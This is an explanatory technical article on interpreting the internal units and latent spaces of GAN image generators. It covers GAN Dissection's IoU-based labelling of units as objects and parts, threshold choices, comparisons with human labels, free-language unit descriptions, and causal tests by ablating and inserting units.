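# Interpreting the Internal Features of GAN Generators as Objects, Parts and Poses

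## How a GAN generator turns numbers into an image

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a machine-learning system that learns from a collection of pictures, such as photographs of faces, kitchens or churches, to make new ones like them. Its generator is a neural network that computes an image from a list of random numbers, called the latent code. Nobody tells the network during training what a door or an eye is, but a trained generator puts doors on buildings and almost never in the sky, so its internal values must contain information about such things. Interpreting a generator means working out which internal values represent which concepts (properties a person can name and check in the image), and then testing whether that interpretation is correct.

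### Adversarial training

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, proposed training the generator G against a second network, the discriminator D. D receives an image and outputs the probability that it came from the training set and not from G. The authors compared G to counterfeiters and D to the police, with progress on either side forcing the other to improve. In symbols, the two networks play the game

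$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

where $x$ ranges over training images and $z$ over random latent codes. Training alternates between an update to D that raises this quantity and an update to G that lowers it. (Early on, D rejects G's crude output with near certainty, the second term goes flat, and G gets almost no signal about how to improve. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore suggested having G maximise $\log D(G(z))$ instead.) If the networks could represent any function, the game would have a single solution: G's images follow exactly the distribution of the training images, and D can do no better than answer 1/2 every time. Actual training can miss this solution, for example through mode collapse, where G turns many different latent codes into the same few pictures.

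After training, users usually keep only the generator, G. Training depended only on the finished images and did not reward G for organizing its internal values clearly. If an internal value corresponds to a concept, that is a by-product of training, so researchers cannot assume that such correspondences exist.

### One image, layer by layer

Much of the early interpretation work examined Progressive GAN, a design introduced in *Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation* (2017). In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), Bau, Zhu and colleagues studied a version with 15 convolutional layers that generates 256×256-pixel images of kitchens. A convolutional layer consists of channels, and each channel produces a grid of values called its feature map. To compute one value, a channel typically takes a weighted sum over a 3×3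 neighbourhood in all the feature maps of the previous layer, then applies a simple nonlinear function. The weights are the same at every position, so a channel performs the same computation everywhere in the image. A channel together with its feature map is called a unit.

The generator starts with 512 random numbers drawn from a Gaussian distribution. The first layer turns them into 512 feature maps of 4×4 cells each, and the second layer recombines those maps. The network then doubles the width and height of every map and applies two more layers, repeating these two steps until the maps reach full resolution.

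| Layers | Grid of each feature map | Units per layer | Image pixels under one cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 4×4 | 512 | 64×64 |
| 3–4 | 8×8 | 512 | 32×32 |
| 5–6 | 16×16 | 512 | 16×16 |
| 7–8 | 32×32 | 256 | 8×8 |
| 9–10 | 64×64 | 128 | 4×4 |
| 11–12 | 128×128 | 64 | 2×2 |
| 13–14 | 256×256 | 32 | 1 |
| 15 | 256×256 | 3 (red, green, blue) | 1 |

The last column gives the patch of the image that each cell covers. A cell also affects pixels somewhat beyond its patch, because every later 3×3 convolution mixes neighbouring cells. The 1024-pixel version of Progressive GAN works the same way but doubles the resolution two more times, and has 23.1 million trainable weights.

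Which layer to examine depends on what an interpreter is looking for, because layers at different resolutions represent different kinds of concept. *GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) compared the layers of a generator of living-room images. In the first layer, almost no units matched an object, though two weakly matched the ceiling. Many units in the middle layers, 4 to 7, matched objects and their parts, while units from layer 10 onwards matched materials, edges and colours.

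### The question an interpreter has to answer

Cut the generator at any layer, and write $r$ for all the feature maps that come out of it. Let $h$ be the layers up to the cut and $f$ the layers after it. Then

$$r = h(z), \qquad x = f(r), \qquad \text{so} \quad x = f(h(z)) = G(z).$$

At layer 4 of the kitchen generator, $r$ consists of 512 maps of 8×8 cells, or 32,768 numbers.

In Progressive GAN, $f$ computes the whole picture from $r$ alone. If the picture shows a tree, $r$ must contain that information, which can be recovered by running $f$ and looking at the result. Bau and colleagues pointed out that asking whether a layer contains information about trees is therefore pointless, since it always does. The open question is how the layer encodes that information.

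The information about the tree could be spread across all 512 units, so that no separable part of $r$ corresponds to the tree. Or a small set of units could hold it, so that the tree at a given place depends mainly on the values of those units at that place and hardly at all on the other units. Bau and colleagues call the second arrangement an explicit representation. Explicitness is a matter of degree, and a generator can represent one concept explicitly while spreading the information about another across all the units.

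### Why a unit in a generator is not a detector

Labelling single units began with image classifiers, and some of its terms are misleading when applied to generators. A classifier starts with a picture. Bau and colleagues describe a unit in a scene classifier that activates on aeroplanes, although the training labels named only kinds of scene, such as "runway" and "hangar". "Aeroplane detector" is a fair name for this unit because the aeroplane is in the picture before the unit responds.

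Unit 381 in the kitchen generator is active where lamp shades appear in the finished image. It activates before the image exists, as one step in the computation that draws the lamp shade, so it can't be detecting one.

Unlike a detector, a generator's unit does not classify an existing picture, so any error lies in the label that a person gave it. The label is also a prediction about what later layers will do, and that prediction can be wrong. For example, when Bau and colleagues switched on a set of "door" units in the middle of a tree, no door appeared. A unit can also be active wherever lamp shades appear without helping to draw them, because it depends on the same latent code as the units that do. Measuring how well a unit's active region overlaps an object, usually by intersection over union (IoU), cannot rule this out, but an intervention can, by setting the unit to a chosen value and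 observing how the picture changes.

One can show a photograph to a classifier and read its units' activations. A generator takes a latent code as input, so to study a real photograph, one must first find a latent code from which the generator reproduces it. This step is called inversion.

### StyleGAN and its four spaces

In Progressive GAN, the latent code enters only at the first layer. StyleGAN, introduced by Karras, Laine and Aila (2018) in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*, instead starts every image from the same learned block of 4×4×512 numbers. The latent code affects the image only through numbers called styles, which adjust the feature maps at each layer. Separate random noise determines incidental details such as the exact placement of hairs.

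The code begins as 512 random numbers in a space called Z. An eight-layer mapping network converts it into another 512 numbers in a space called W. Each layer of the generator then derives its own styles from the numbers in W.

Karras and colleagues argue that W can be less distorted than Z. The random numbers in Z follow a fixed distribution, but the generated images have to follow the distribution of the training data. If the training set contains no long-haired men, no region of Z should produce one, so the space has to bend to close the gap, and moving in a straight line through Z no longer changes hair length alone. W has no prescribed distribution, so the mapping network is free to undo much of the bending. Karras and colleagues expected training to encourage this because a straighter space should make realistic images easier to produce, though this is a conjecture.

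Styles at different layers control different aspects of the image. Karras and colleagues generated faces using some styles from one latent code and the rest from another. Styles at the coarse grids (4×4 and 8×8) transferred pose, face shape, general hair style and eyeglasses. Those at 16×16 and 32×32 transferred smaller facial features and whether the eyes were open, and the finest ones transferred mainly the colour scheme and fine texture.

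The original StyleGAN used two style numbers per feature map, a scale and an offset. StyleGAN2, which Karras, Laine and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN*, needs one. It multiplies the convolution weights:

$$w'_{ijk} = s_i \, w_{ijk}$$

Here $i$ is the incoming feature map, $j$ the outgoing one, $k$ the position within the filter and $s_i$ the style number. A second step rescales the weights for each outgoing map so that the expected spread of its values stays constant. Doubling $s_i$ therefore doubles the weight of map $i$ relative to the other maps, across the whole map. If changing a style number alters only the mouth, that is because of where its feature map is active.

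A style channel is a single number that scales one channel of one layer. *StyleSpace Analysis* (Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman, 2020) named the space of all style channels S and compared it with the other latent spaces, including W+, in which each layer receives its own W vector. For a StyleGAN2 that makes 1024-pixel images, the sizes of these spaces are as follows.

| Space | Numbers | What changing one number affects |
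|---|---|---|
| Z | 512 | potentially the whole W vector, through the mapping network |
| W | 512 | the styles of every layer |
| W+ | 9,216 (18 × 512) | the styles of one layer |
| S | 9,088 | one channel of one layer |

The generator has 9,088 style channels, of which 6,048 scale its feature maps. The other 3,040 control how the generator converts feature maps into red, green and blue, and Wu and colleagues found that these change only colour.

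Every picture that StyleGAN2 makes in the normal way comes from 512 numbers. Its 9,088 styles are fixed functions of those numbers, so the larger spaces contain no additional normal pictures, and normal pictures occupy a thin slice of S. Changing a single style channel generally moves off that slice. This allows finer control than W does, but it can make pictures less realistic. When Wu and colleagues fed 18 unrelated W vectors to the 18 layers, the pictures looked somewhat less natural.

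People prefer one space to another mostly because of how disentangled it is. A representation is disentangled if each component controls one concept and leaves the others alone. (W and S score better than Z on measures of this; the scores come with the discussion of style channels.)

StyleGAN's later layers also receive their own styles and noise, so $r$ does not determine the picture by itself. Anyone who alters $r$ must therefore hold the later styles and noise constant for a comparison with the original picture to mean much.

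### Three things one can try to interpret

Anyone interpreting a GAN generator has to choose what kind of component to name. In *Interpreting Generative Adversarial Networks for Interactive Image Generation*, Zhou (2021) compares two of the options, units and latent directions.

- A unit suits objects and parts that have a place in the picture, because one can switch it on or off at chosen cells (a style channel is the StyleGAN counterpart, though it scales the whole map at once).
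- A latent direction is a vector $n$ that, added to the latent code, changes the picture in a consistent way, $x' = G(z + \lambda n)$ with $\lambda$ setting the strength; it suits properties of the picture as a whole, such as pose, age or lighting.
- A factor of the feature maps is a recurring combination of units, along with a map of how strongly it is present at each cell, and it suits dividing pictures into parts without labels.

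The options overlap. A unit is a factor that involves only one channel, and a style channel is a direction in S that runs along a single axis. The options differ in how much they mix channels. A single channel is easy to inspect and switch off, but it may not represent the whole concept.

### GANs in 2025 and 2026

GANs are no longer the usual way to generate images. Diffusion models, which start from noise and remove it over many steps, train more stably and scale better than GANs, and soon overtook them in quality and diversity (*Vision-centric generative AI models*, 2026). The survey identifies autoregressive transformers, which build an image piece by piece, as the other family of successors.

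GANs are still faster than ordinary diffusion models because they generate an image in one pass through the network instead of tens or hundreds. They also remain in use where data are scarce. For example, *Beyond Data Scarcity Optimizing R3GAN for Medical Image Generation from Small Datasets* (2025) applies one to embryo images. In *LatentGandr*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) write that StyleGAN2 is still widely used for image synthesis, style transfer and data augmentation, and they consider the latent spaces of GANs easier to interpret than those of diffusion models.

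Newer GANs are not necessarily easier to interpret than StyleGAN2. In *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) built R3GAN with a more stable training loss and a modernised convolutional network. On 256-pixel faces, it reached a Fréchet inception distance (FID) of 2.75, against 3.78 for StyleGAN2. FID measures how much generated images differ statistically from real ones; lower is better. The R3GAN design removed the mapping network and the styles, so it has no W, W+ or S, and an interpreter can study only units, factors and directions in Z. Huang and colleagues call the model unsuitable for direct use in image editing, and they had not tested it on large-scale text-to-image generation.

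Hyun, Lee and Heo (2025), in *Scalable GANs with Transformers*, went further and replaced the convolutional generator with a transformer that outputs a compressed version of the image, which a separate network decodes into pixels. On ImageNet, a varied collection of photographs in a thousand classes, the model reached an FID of 2.18 at 256 pixels. Moving smoothly between two latent codes still works in this model, so there is some reason to expect latent directions to carry over, although units would need a new definition.

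Adversarial training is also used to speed up diffusion models. *Understanding Diffusion Acceleration* (2026) reviews methods in which a discriminator helps to train a fast "student" copy of a slow diffusion model, for images, video and super-resolution. *Kandinsky 5.0* (2025), which presents a family of image and video models, uses a discriminator to restore visual quality lost in cutting a model to 16 network evaluations. *ROAD* (2026) reduces generation to a single step with a GAN loss alone. The resulting network turns noise into an image in one pass, as a GAN generator does, but has the internal layers of a diffusion model.

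## Matching single units to objects and parts

The most direct way to interpret a generator is to find which object each of its units corresponds to. Bau and colleagues automated this in 2018 with GAN Dissection. The method uses a segmentation network to label what each pixel of a picture shows, then compares the areas where a unit is active with the areas labeled as each kind of object. In layer 4 of a generator of church pictures, for example, they matched unit 365 to trees, unit 43 to domes, unit 14 to grass and unit 276 to towers. Such a match does not prove that the unit helps produce the object.

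### The procedure

To label the units of one layer:

1. Generate images from random latent codes and keep the layer's feature maps for each image. Bau and colleagues measured overlap on 1,000 images.
2. Run the segmentation network on the images. For every concept in its vocabulary it returns a mask, which is 1 on the pixels that show the concept and 0 elsewhere.
3. Enlarge each unit's feature map to the size of the image, filling in values smoothly between the cells.
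4. Pick a threshold and mark the pixels where the enlarged map exceeds it. These pixels are the unit's active region.
5. Compute the IoU between the active region and the mask of every concept.
6. Label the unit with the concept that has the highest IoU, provided the score clears a minimum.

For unit $u$ and concept $c$, the score is

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{u,c} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_z\,\big|(r_u^{\uparrow} > t_{u,c}) \wedge s_c(x)\big|}{\mathbb{E}_z\,\big|(r_u^{\uparrow} > t_{u,c}) \vee s_c(x)\big|}$$

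where $r_u^{\uparrow}$ is the enlarged feature map, $t_{u,c}$ the threshold, $s_c(x)$ the mask for the concept in the image $x = G(z)$, and the bars count pixels.

Suppose a unit is active on 300 pixels of an image, a table covers 500 pixels, and 200 pixels belong to both. The union has 300 + 500 − 200 = 600 pixels, so the IoU is 200/600 = 0.33. The formula averages over images before it divides, so images without a table also affect the IoU. If the same unit is also active on 100 pixels of a second image with no table, the union grows to 700 pixels and the IoU falls to 0.29.

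Bau and colleagues' examples include unit 65 in layer 3 of a dining-room generator, which matches tables with an IoU of 0.34, and unit 37 in layer 4 of a living-room generator, which matches sofas with an IoU of 0.29. The tables that unit 65 matches differ in colour, material, shape, viewing angle and clutter, so the unit is not tied to one look.

Even a good unit stays far below 1, partly because the feature maps are coarse. In layers 3 and 4 one cell stands for 32×32 pixels, so the enlarged map is a smooth blob that cannot follow the legs of a table. The segmentation network also makes mistakes. When Bau and colleagues revised the method in 2020, they gave its mean IoU as 23.4% for objects, 28.8% for parts and 54.2% for materials. (These are averages over hundreds of classes, many of them rare, and the network is probably better at tables than at most things.)

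Several units usually share a label. In layer 3 of the dining-room generator, 31 of the 512 units matched tables or parts of tables, and in layer 4 of the living-room generator, 65 of 512 matched sofas. The method returns a ranked list of candidate units for each concept, and it would be wrong to treat any one of them as "the table unit".

The possible labels depend on the segmentation network's vocabulary, which comes mainly from ADE20K, a set of annotated scene photographs. The 2020 version had 335 kinds of object, 1,452 parts, 25 materials and 11 colours. Bau and colleagues split every object's bounding box into top, bottom, left and right halves and counted each half as a part, which produced 1,340 parts. A part label can therefore mean "upper half of an oven" rather than a named component like a drawer or a tap. This vocabulary would be of little use for a generator of faces. Interpreting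 one would require a segmentation network trained on facial features.

### Choosing the threshold

In 2018 Bau and colleagues chose a separate threshold for every pair of unit and concept. They took the one that maximises the information quality ratio

$$t_{u,c} = \arg\max_t \frac{I\big(r_u^{\uparrow} > t;\; s_c(x)\big)}{H\big(r_u^{\uparrow} > t,\; s_c(x)\big)}$$

on a separate set of images. $H$ is the joint entropy, the total uncertainty about whether a pixel is in the active region and whether it shows the concept. $I$ is the mutual information, the part of that uncertainty that the two have in common. The ratio is 0 if knowing one tells nothing about the other and 1 if each determines the other.

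We can illustrate the rule by trying three thresholds on a hypothetical unit, using a sample of 10,000 pixels, 500 of which a table covers.

| Threshold | Active pixels | Of these, on the table | IoU | $I/H$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1,200 | 400 | 0.31 | 0.14 |
| Medium | 300 | 200 | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| High | 100 | 90 | 0.18 | 0.11 |

The low threshold captures most of the table but also a lot of the background. The high one includes almost nothing but table, but it misses most of the table. The rule selects the medium threshold from the three.

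The 2020 version is simpler because it uses one threshold per unit for all concepts. It sets the threshold so that the top 1% of the unit's values, over all positions and images, count as active. In the example this is the high threshold, since 100 is 1% of 10,000, and it lowers the same unit's IoU from 0.33 to 0.18.

Scores under the two rules are not comparable. The active region under the 2020 top-1% rule always covers 1% of the pixels, so a concept that covers a larger share $p$ can score at most $0.01/p$, even if the unit is active only within that concept. For example, a concept that fills 20% of the pixels cannot score above 0.05. The 2018 rule has no such ceiling, because a common concept can have a lower threshold and a larger region. However, the 2020 rule gives every unit one fixed region, which is easier to display and leaves less room for tuning a unit until it fits some concept.

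Work on classifiers suggests that the choice of threshold also affects which label a unit gets. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) varied the range of activations on 100 units and found that wide ranges tended to produce colour labels, while narrow, high ranges tended to produce object labels. It explains this by suggesting that a unit can follow different concepts at different activation levels. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) found that the lower activations, which a top-1% threshold excludes, also affect a classifier's predictions. Nobody seems to have repeated these experiments on a generator, but they are a good reason to label units at two or three thresholds and distrust labels that change.

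IoU is a fairly good measure. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested 18 measures with two checks on vision and language models. One check randomly deleted half of a concept's labels, and the other randomly added labels until there were twice as many. A sound measure should give a lower score in both cases, and IoU was one of five that passed. But correlation did better than IoU on units with known meanings, scoring 0.88 against 0.81 on a scale where 1 means that every correct label outranks every wrong one. Oikarinen and colleagues attribute the gap to thresholding, which discards information and rarely suits all units equally. One could just as easily correlate a generator's enlarged feature maps with the masks, which requires no threshold.

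### Which layers to examine

In the living-room generator, units in the middle layers match objects and parts, while units in the late layers match materials, edges and colours. Units in layers 4 to 6 match the widest variety of objects. Units in the first layer match almost nothing because that layer is only one step from the random latent code and its information is still entangled.

The kitchen generator followed the same pattern, with the most matches in layer 5, where Bau and colleagues counted 19 object units, 41 part units, one material unit and six colour units at an IoU above 0.04. This generator seems to build its kitchens more from parts than from whole objects. The long list of part concepts doesn't seem to explain the difference, because the same vocabulary matched 51 kinds of object and only 22 parts in the last convolutional layer of a scene classifier. The classifier's object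 units were also at the end of the network, whereas the generator's last layers deal with pixels.

Someone looking for objects in a 256-pixel Progressive GAN should therefore start with layers 4 to 6, but these numbers won't carry over to other designs. Dissecting every layer takes little extra work, since the same images and masks can be used for all of them, and the number of matched units in each layer shows where to look.

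The matches also reflect the training pictures. A kitchen generator has units for stoves, cabinets and the legs of tall stools, and a conference-room generator has separate units for a person's head and body. Bau and colleagues used the number of matched units to compare versions of one generator. Giving the discriminator statistics about a whole batch of images made the output more realistic and raised the variety of matched concepts by more than 40%. Normalising the feature maps at every pixel then added 19% more matched units. During training on bedrooms, the number of matched units rose as the pictures improved. However, the segmentation network also works better on more realistic pictures, which weakens the evidence that better generators are more interpretable.

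### How the labels compare with human judgement

Bau and colleagues checked the automatic labels against human labels for all 512 units in layer 4 of the living-room generator. Paid annotators saw the images that activated each unit most, with the active regions highlighted, and described those regions in one or two words. Each unit got 5 to 9 descriptions, for a total of 3,728. The researchers counted a unit as interpretable to humans if at least half of its descriptions used the same word, such as "sofa" or "fireplace". A second group of annotators then rated the labels.

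| Result | Units |
|---|---|
| Examined | 512 |
| With a consistent human label | 201 |
| Of these, with an automatic label at IoU above 0.05 | 154 |
| Of these, with the same word as the human label | 104 |
| Automatic labels rated accurate, of the 154 | 149 |

Most of the 50 labels that used a different word were close in meaning, such as "ottoman" for "sofa" or "painting" for "picture", which is why many more labels were rated accurate than matched exactly.

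The figure of 149 out of 154, or 97%, covers only units that people had already found clear, so it does not measure the method's accuracy over the whole layer. The study reports no automatic labels for the other 311 units, 61% of the layer, though the method may well have labelled some of them. If it labelled 100, for instance, its accuracy over the whole layer could be between 59% (149 of 254) and 98% (249 of 254). Someone who dissects a new generator has no annotators to pick out the clear units first, so they should not expect 97%.

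The 311 units may still be meaningful. Some may have failed only because annotators split between synonyms like "sofa" and "couch". Others may correspond to a shape or position that is hard to name in two words, or to several unrelated things. Some may matter only in combination with other units, in which case no label for a single unit would be right. The study does show that the clear cases are a minority, since 149 of 512 units, or 29%, had both a consistent human label and an accurate automatic one.

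The ratings may also be somewhat generous, because people judged labels by a unit's top images. Oikarinen and colleagues show that this amounts to measuring recall, the share of the active cases that the label covers, and that recall does not distinguish a correct label from one that is too broad. In their example, a unit responds to dogs and cats. "Animal" and "pet" both fit all of its top images, so both have a recall of 1. But only three of the six animal pictures in their set show pets, so "animal" has an IoU of 0.5, while "pet" has an IoU of 1.

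### Wrong and missing labels

Of the 201 units with a consistent human label, 47 got no confident automatic label. In some cases the segmentation network's vocabulary didn't include the concept. For example, unit 11 in layer 4 is active on letterboxing, the white stripes above and below some pictures, which any person can see at once.

Newer segmentation networks accept any list of words, and La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, used one to label the units of classifiers. One unit seemed to follow shop windows, which ADE20K does not label, so it got "trade name" and "brand" instead, with an IoU of 0.093. When they added the missing concepts, the new labels included them and the IoU rose. The user changes only the vocabulary, so if a guessed concept is wrong, the method picks one that fits better. The method would also work for generators,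 since the masks come from finished pictures. It might not help with the letterbox unit, because La Rosa and Gilpin found that abstract patterns remain hard for such networks. The labels also depend on the source of the masks. For the highest activations, only 56% of the concepts in the labels were the same with masks from the network as with masks drawn by people, though many of the differences were small, such as "CD player" instead of "video player".

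The five labels that annotators rejected had a different cause. The method labeled one unit "ceiling", but people called it a sofa unit because its 20 top pictures mostly highlighted sofas. Over the full 1,000 pictures, the unit was active on ceilings more often, so the human label rested on too little evidence. It is still common to present a unit by a row of its top images, and a reader who sees only those would make the same mistake.

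Distorted images cause false matches because segmentation networks are trained on real photographs and can mislabel other images. In an older bedroom generator, for example, Bau and colleagues found units matched to "sky", "ground" and "building". They then filtered units by the realism of their images. For each unit, they took the 10,000 images that activated it most out of 200,000 generated, computed the FID between these and 50,000 real photographs, and excluded the unit if the FID was 55 or more. This removed most of the odd labels. The right cut-off depends on the generator and its training data.

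A high IoU doesn't rule out this sort of error. La Rosa and Gilpin examined a bird classifier that had been probed with ordinary scene photographs and found a "pool table" label with an IoU of 0.328, almost the score of the published table unit, even though the network was trained only on birds. The photographs were foreign to the classifier, which can't happen with a generator because it produces its own images, but the example shows that a spurious match can still score well.

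Then there is the minimum score. The 2018 study counted a match if the IoU exceeded 0.05 and the pixel accuracy exceeded 0.75, and the 2020 study asked for an IoU above 0.04. If a unit's active region and an object are equally large, an IoU of 0.05 means that less than a tenth of the region lies on the object. Whether that is impressive depends on how much overlap would occur by chance:

- With the top-1% rule, an active region placed independently of the concept has an expected IoU of at most 0.01, however common the concept. The 2020 cut-off is thus at least four times the chance level, and stricter than it looks.
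- With a separate threshold for each concept, the region can be large. If the region and the concept each cover 13% of the pixels and have nothing to do with each other, the expected IoU is 0.07. They also agree on 77% of pixels, mostly because both are absent, so the pair would pass both of the 2018 tests.

Chance overlap is also higher for objects that usually appear in the same place. For example, a unit that is active near the top of every picture will overlap with ceilings. A simple check is to pair each unit's active regions with the masks of other, randomly chosen pictures and recompute the IoU. If the score barely falls, the label reflects position rather than the object.

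Unit 314 in the kitchen generator matches windows. Bau and colleagues tested it on 800 pictures with a large window and 800 without, and its peak activation predicted which pictures had one with 78.2% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. But the generator also drew large windows while unit 314 was inactive, presumably using other units. The evidence therefore supports the label "window" for unit 314, but doesn't show that this unit alone explains how the generator draws windows.

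### Labels in free language

A fixed vocabulary can't express "the top of a building or bus", which is how one annotator described a unit in BigGAN, a large generator from 2018. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) introduced MILAN, a system that writes such descriptions itself. It represents a unit by the 15 images that activate it most, with the most active regions marked, and searches for the description $d$ that maximises

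$$\log p(d \mid E) - \lambda \log p(d)$$

where $E$ is the set of marked regions. The first term is high for descriptions that a person would give of these regions, and the second penalises phrases that people use for any unit at all. The weight $\lambda$ is 0.2. Two small neural networks estimate the probabilities, having learned from about 60,000 descriptions by paid annotators.

This dataset includes generators, unlike most work on language labels. It covers 3,744 units from a BigGAN trained on ImageNet and 4,992 from one trained on photographs of places, with three human descriptions of each unit. These descriptions confirm the pattern across layers without the use of a segmentation network. In the ImageNet version, adjectives rise from 7.8% of the words for the earliest layer to 22.8% for the layer nearest the image, as the descriptions shift from things to colours and textures.

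The paper scores MILAN by BERTScore, which measures how close two texts are in meaning, with 1 for identical texts. After training on 90% of a BigGAN's units, MILAN scored 0.49 (ImageNet) and 0.52 (places) on the rest. After training on classifiers alone, it scored only 0.34 on BigGAN. For example, it described a "sea life" unit as "similar color patterns". *CoSy* (2024), a paper on evaluating such descriptions, says that needing a hand-made dataset limits MILAN's use elsewhere, and the drop to 0.34 supports this. People's descriptions of the same BigGAN unit scored only 0.26 and 0.24 against one another. MILAN's higher scores don't mean it describes units better than people do, since it may simply have learned the annotators' stock phrases. Its labels for 374 held-out units of the ImageNet BigGAN used just 112 different words. The paper calls MILAN's descriptions partial and potentially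 noisy. They are also based only on top images, which can mislead, as with the sofa that was really a ceiling.

Later systems test their descriptions by experiment. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024) uses a language model to propose labels from a unit's top images, generates new pictures for each label, and keeps the label whose pictures activate the unit best. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) introduces MAIA, an agent built on a vision-language model. MAIA writes small programs that generate or edit pictures, measures how a unit responds, and revises its hypothesis. On 100 units from each of three recognition networks, its labels predicted activations better than MILAN's and often about as well as human experts' labels. It still needed human steering because it tended to favour its first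 hypothesis and to draw conclusions from a few pictures.

MAIA's approach is still in use. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) builds on its interface to study classifiers, and *AnyBottle* (2026) gives a MAIA agent 25 rounds of experiments to label a learned visual concept. But all of these systems show pictures to a network and read off the activations, and a GAN generator doesn't take pictures as input. An agent would have to experiment with latent codes, or switch units on and off and look at the result. Until someone builds such an agent, the BigGAN descriptions of 2022 seem to be the main evidence on how well free-language labels work for a GAN's units. A practical compromise is to treat such a description as a candidate label, add it to the vocabulary of an open-vocabulary segmentation network, and check whether its IoU is higher than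 the existing label's.

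## Testing whether units cause the objects they match

A unit can match trees without helping to generate them, and IoU measures only the match. To test whether the unit helps cause the trees, one has to change it, leave the rest of the layer alone, and check whether the trees change.

### Switching units off and on

Bau and colleagues test a group of units $U$ with two interventions. Ablation sets these units to zero at a chosen set of cells $P$. Insertion sets them to values $k$ that are typical of the concept. The later layers $f$ then compute the picture as usual:

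$$x_a = f(0,\; r_{\overline{U,P}}), \qquad x_i = f(k,\; r_{\overline{U,P}})$$

Here $r_{\overline{U,P}}$ is the set of values in the layer that stay unchanged. The vector $k$ holds each unit's average value over the cells where the concept appears in the picture. Cells that the concept covers completely count more in this average than cells it covers only partly.

If the units cause trees, $x_a$ should have fewer trees than the original picture and $x_i$ should have more. A segmentation network measures both, and the difference is the average causal effect (ACE):

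$$\delta_{U \to c} = \mathbb{E}_{z,P}[s_c(x_i)] - \mathbb{E}_{z,P}[s_c(x_a)]$$

where $s_c$ is the mask for concept $c$ and the average runs over latent codes and positions. Bau and colleagues divide the masks by the concept's usual coverage, so that rare and common concepts are comparable. Suppose trees normally cover 10% of the tested positions, but 5% after ablation and 40% after insertion. Relative to the normal level these are 0.5 and 4, so the ACE is 3.5.

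The two parts are worth reporting separately. Insertion accounts for 3 of the 3.5 (from 1 up to 4) and ablation for only 0.5 (from 1 down to 0.5). A group of units that could add trees but made no difference when removed would still score 3.

### Picking the units

Objects tend to depend on more than one unit, so the test needs a group. A layer of 512 units has about $4 \times 10^{35}$ possible groups of 20, far too many to try. Bau and colleagues therefore give every unit a coefficient $\alpha_u$ between 0 and 1 for how strongly to intervene on it, and adjust all the coefficients together:

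1. Start from the IoU scores, scaled so that the best-matching unit has a coefficient of 1: $\alpha_u = \mathrm{IoU}_{u,c} / \max_v \mathrm{IoU}_{v,c}$.
2. Draw random latent codes and choose cells to intervene on. At half of the cells the concept is present. At the other half it is absent, but would appear if every unit took its value from $k$. (Most of a church picture is sky, grass or trees, where no setting adds a door, so cells chosen purely at random would provide little information about door units.)
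3. Compute a partial ablation, which multiplies the values at those cells by $1-\alpha$, and a partial insertion, which replaces them with $\alpha \odot k + (1-\alpha) \odot r$. The symbol $\odot$ means that each unit has its own coefficient.
4. Change $\alpha$ by gradient descent to minimise $-\delta_{\alpha \to c} + \lambda \lVert \alpha \rVert_2$, and clip it to the range from 0 to 1 after every step. The second term favours small coefficients, with $\lambda$ setting its weight.
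5. Keep the 20 largest coefficients and set the rest to zero.

The final measurement uses positions chosen without regard to the concept: the whole picture for ablation, and single random cells for insertion.

Keeping only 20 units is a convention that makes different concepts and generators comparable, not an estimate of how many units are needed to generate a tree. In their 2020 version, Bau and colleagues skipped the optimisation and took the 20 units with the highest IoU. For insertion, they set each unit to its top-1% threshold instead of $k$. Selecting units by IoU takes much less computation, and the test is still fair because the evidence of a cause comes from the intervention, not the IoU. However, it can miss units that affect the object but match its outline poorly.

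### What ablation removes

In the clearest result, Bau and colleagues ablated the 20 most tree-specific units in layer 4 of a church generator, and the number of tree pixels over 10,000 random pictures fell by 53.3%. The trees became fewer and smaller, while the buildings stayed the same. So these units help to draw trees, but nearly half of the tree pixels remained, so the other 492 units can draw many of the trees without them.

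The new picture showed walls and windows where a tree had stood in front of a church. Bau and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the generator computes more of the scene than is visible. A less striking explanation is that the later layers fill the gap based on the surrounding building once the tree signal is gone. One could check whether wall and window units in layer 4 were already active at the tree's location before the ablation.

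In a conference-room generator, Bau and colleagues ablated 20 units for each type of object. This removed most of the people, curtains and windows from 1,000 pictures, but only made tables and chairs smaller or sparser. How hard an object is to remove also depends on the type of scene. Windows are about as hard to remove from a bedroom as chairs are from a conference room. In some scenes the generator produced smaller windows or replaced them with something similar, such as a painting.

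Bau and colleagues suggest that an object is hard to remove if the generator never learned that it was optional. A conference room is more or less defined by its chairs, and building codes require bedrooms to have windows. This is plausible, but a simpler possibility is that common objects involve more units, so ablating 20 is not enough. The dining-room generator, for example, has 31 table units. Ablating progressively more units would help separate the two explanations, though it would also damage the rest of the picture more.

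Backup units cause a more general problem for ablation. Imagine two units, either of which can draw a door alone. Ablating one changes nothing, because the other is still there, and so both look irrelevant. Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, address this with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among players. They remove units in many combinations and average what each unit adds:

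$$\gamma(m_i) = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{R} \big[ V(S_i(R) \cup \{m_i\}) - V(S_i(R)) \big]$$

Here $R$ is an order in which to restore the $n$ units, $S_i(R)$ is the set of units that come before unit $m_i$ in that order, and $V$ is the picture the generator makes with only those units working. In the door example, whichever unit comes first gets the credit, so each gets half. There are too many orders to try them all, so Dixit and colleagues use a random sample. The result for each unit is a map of its contribution to every pixel.

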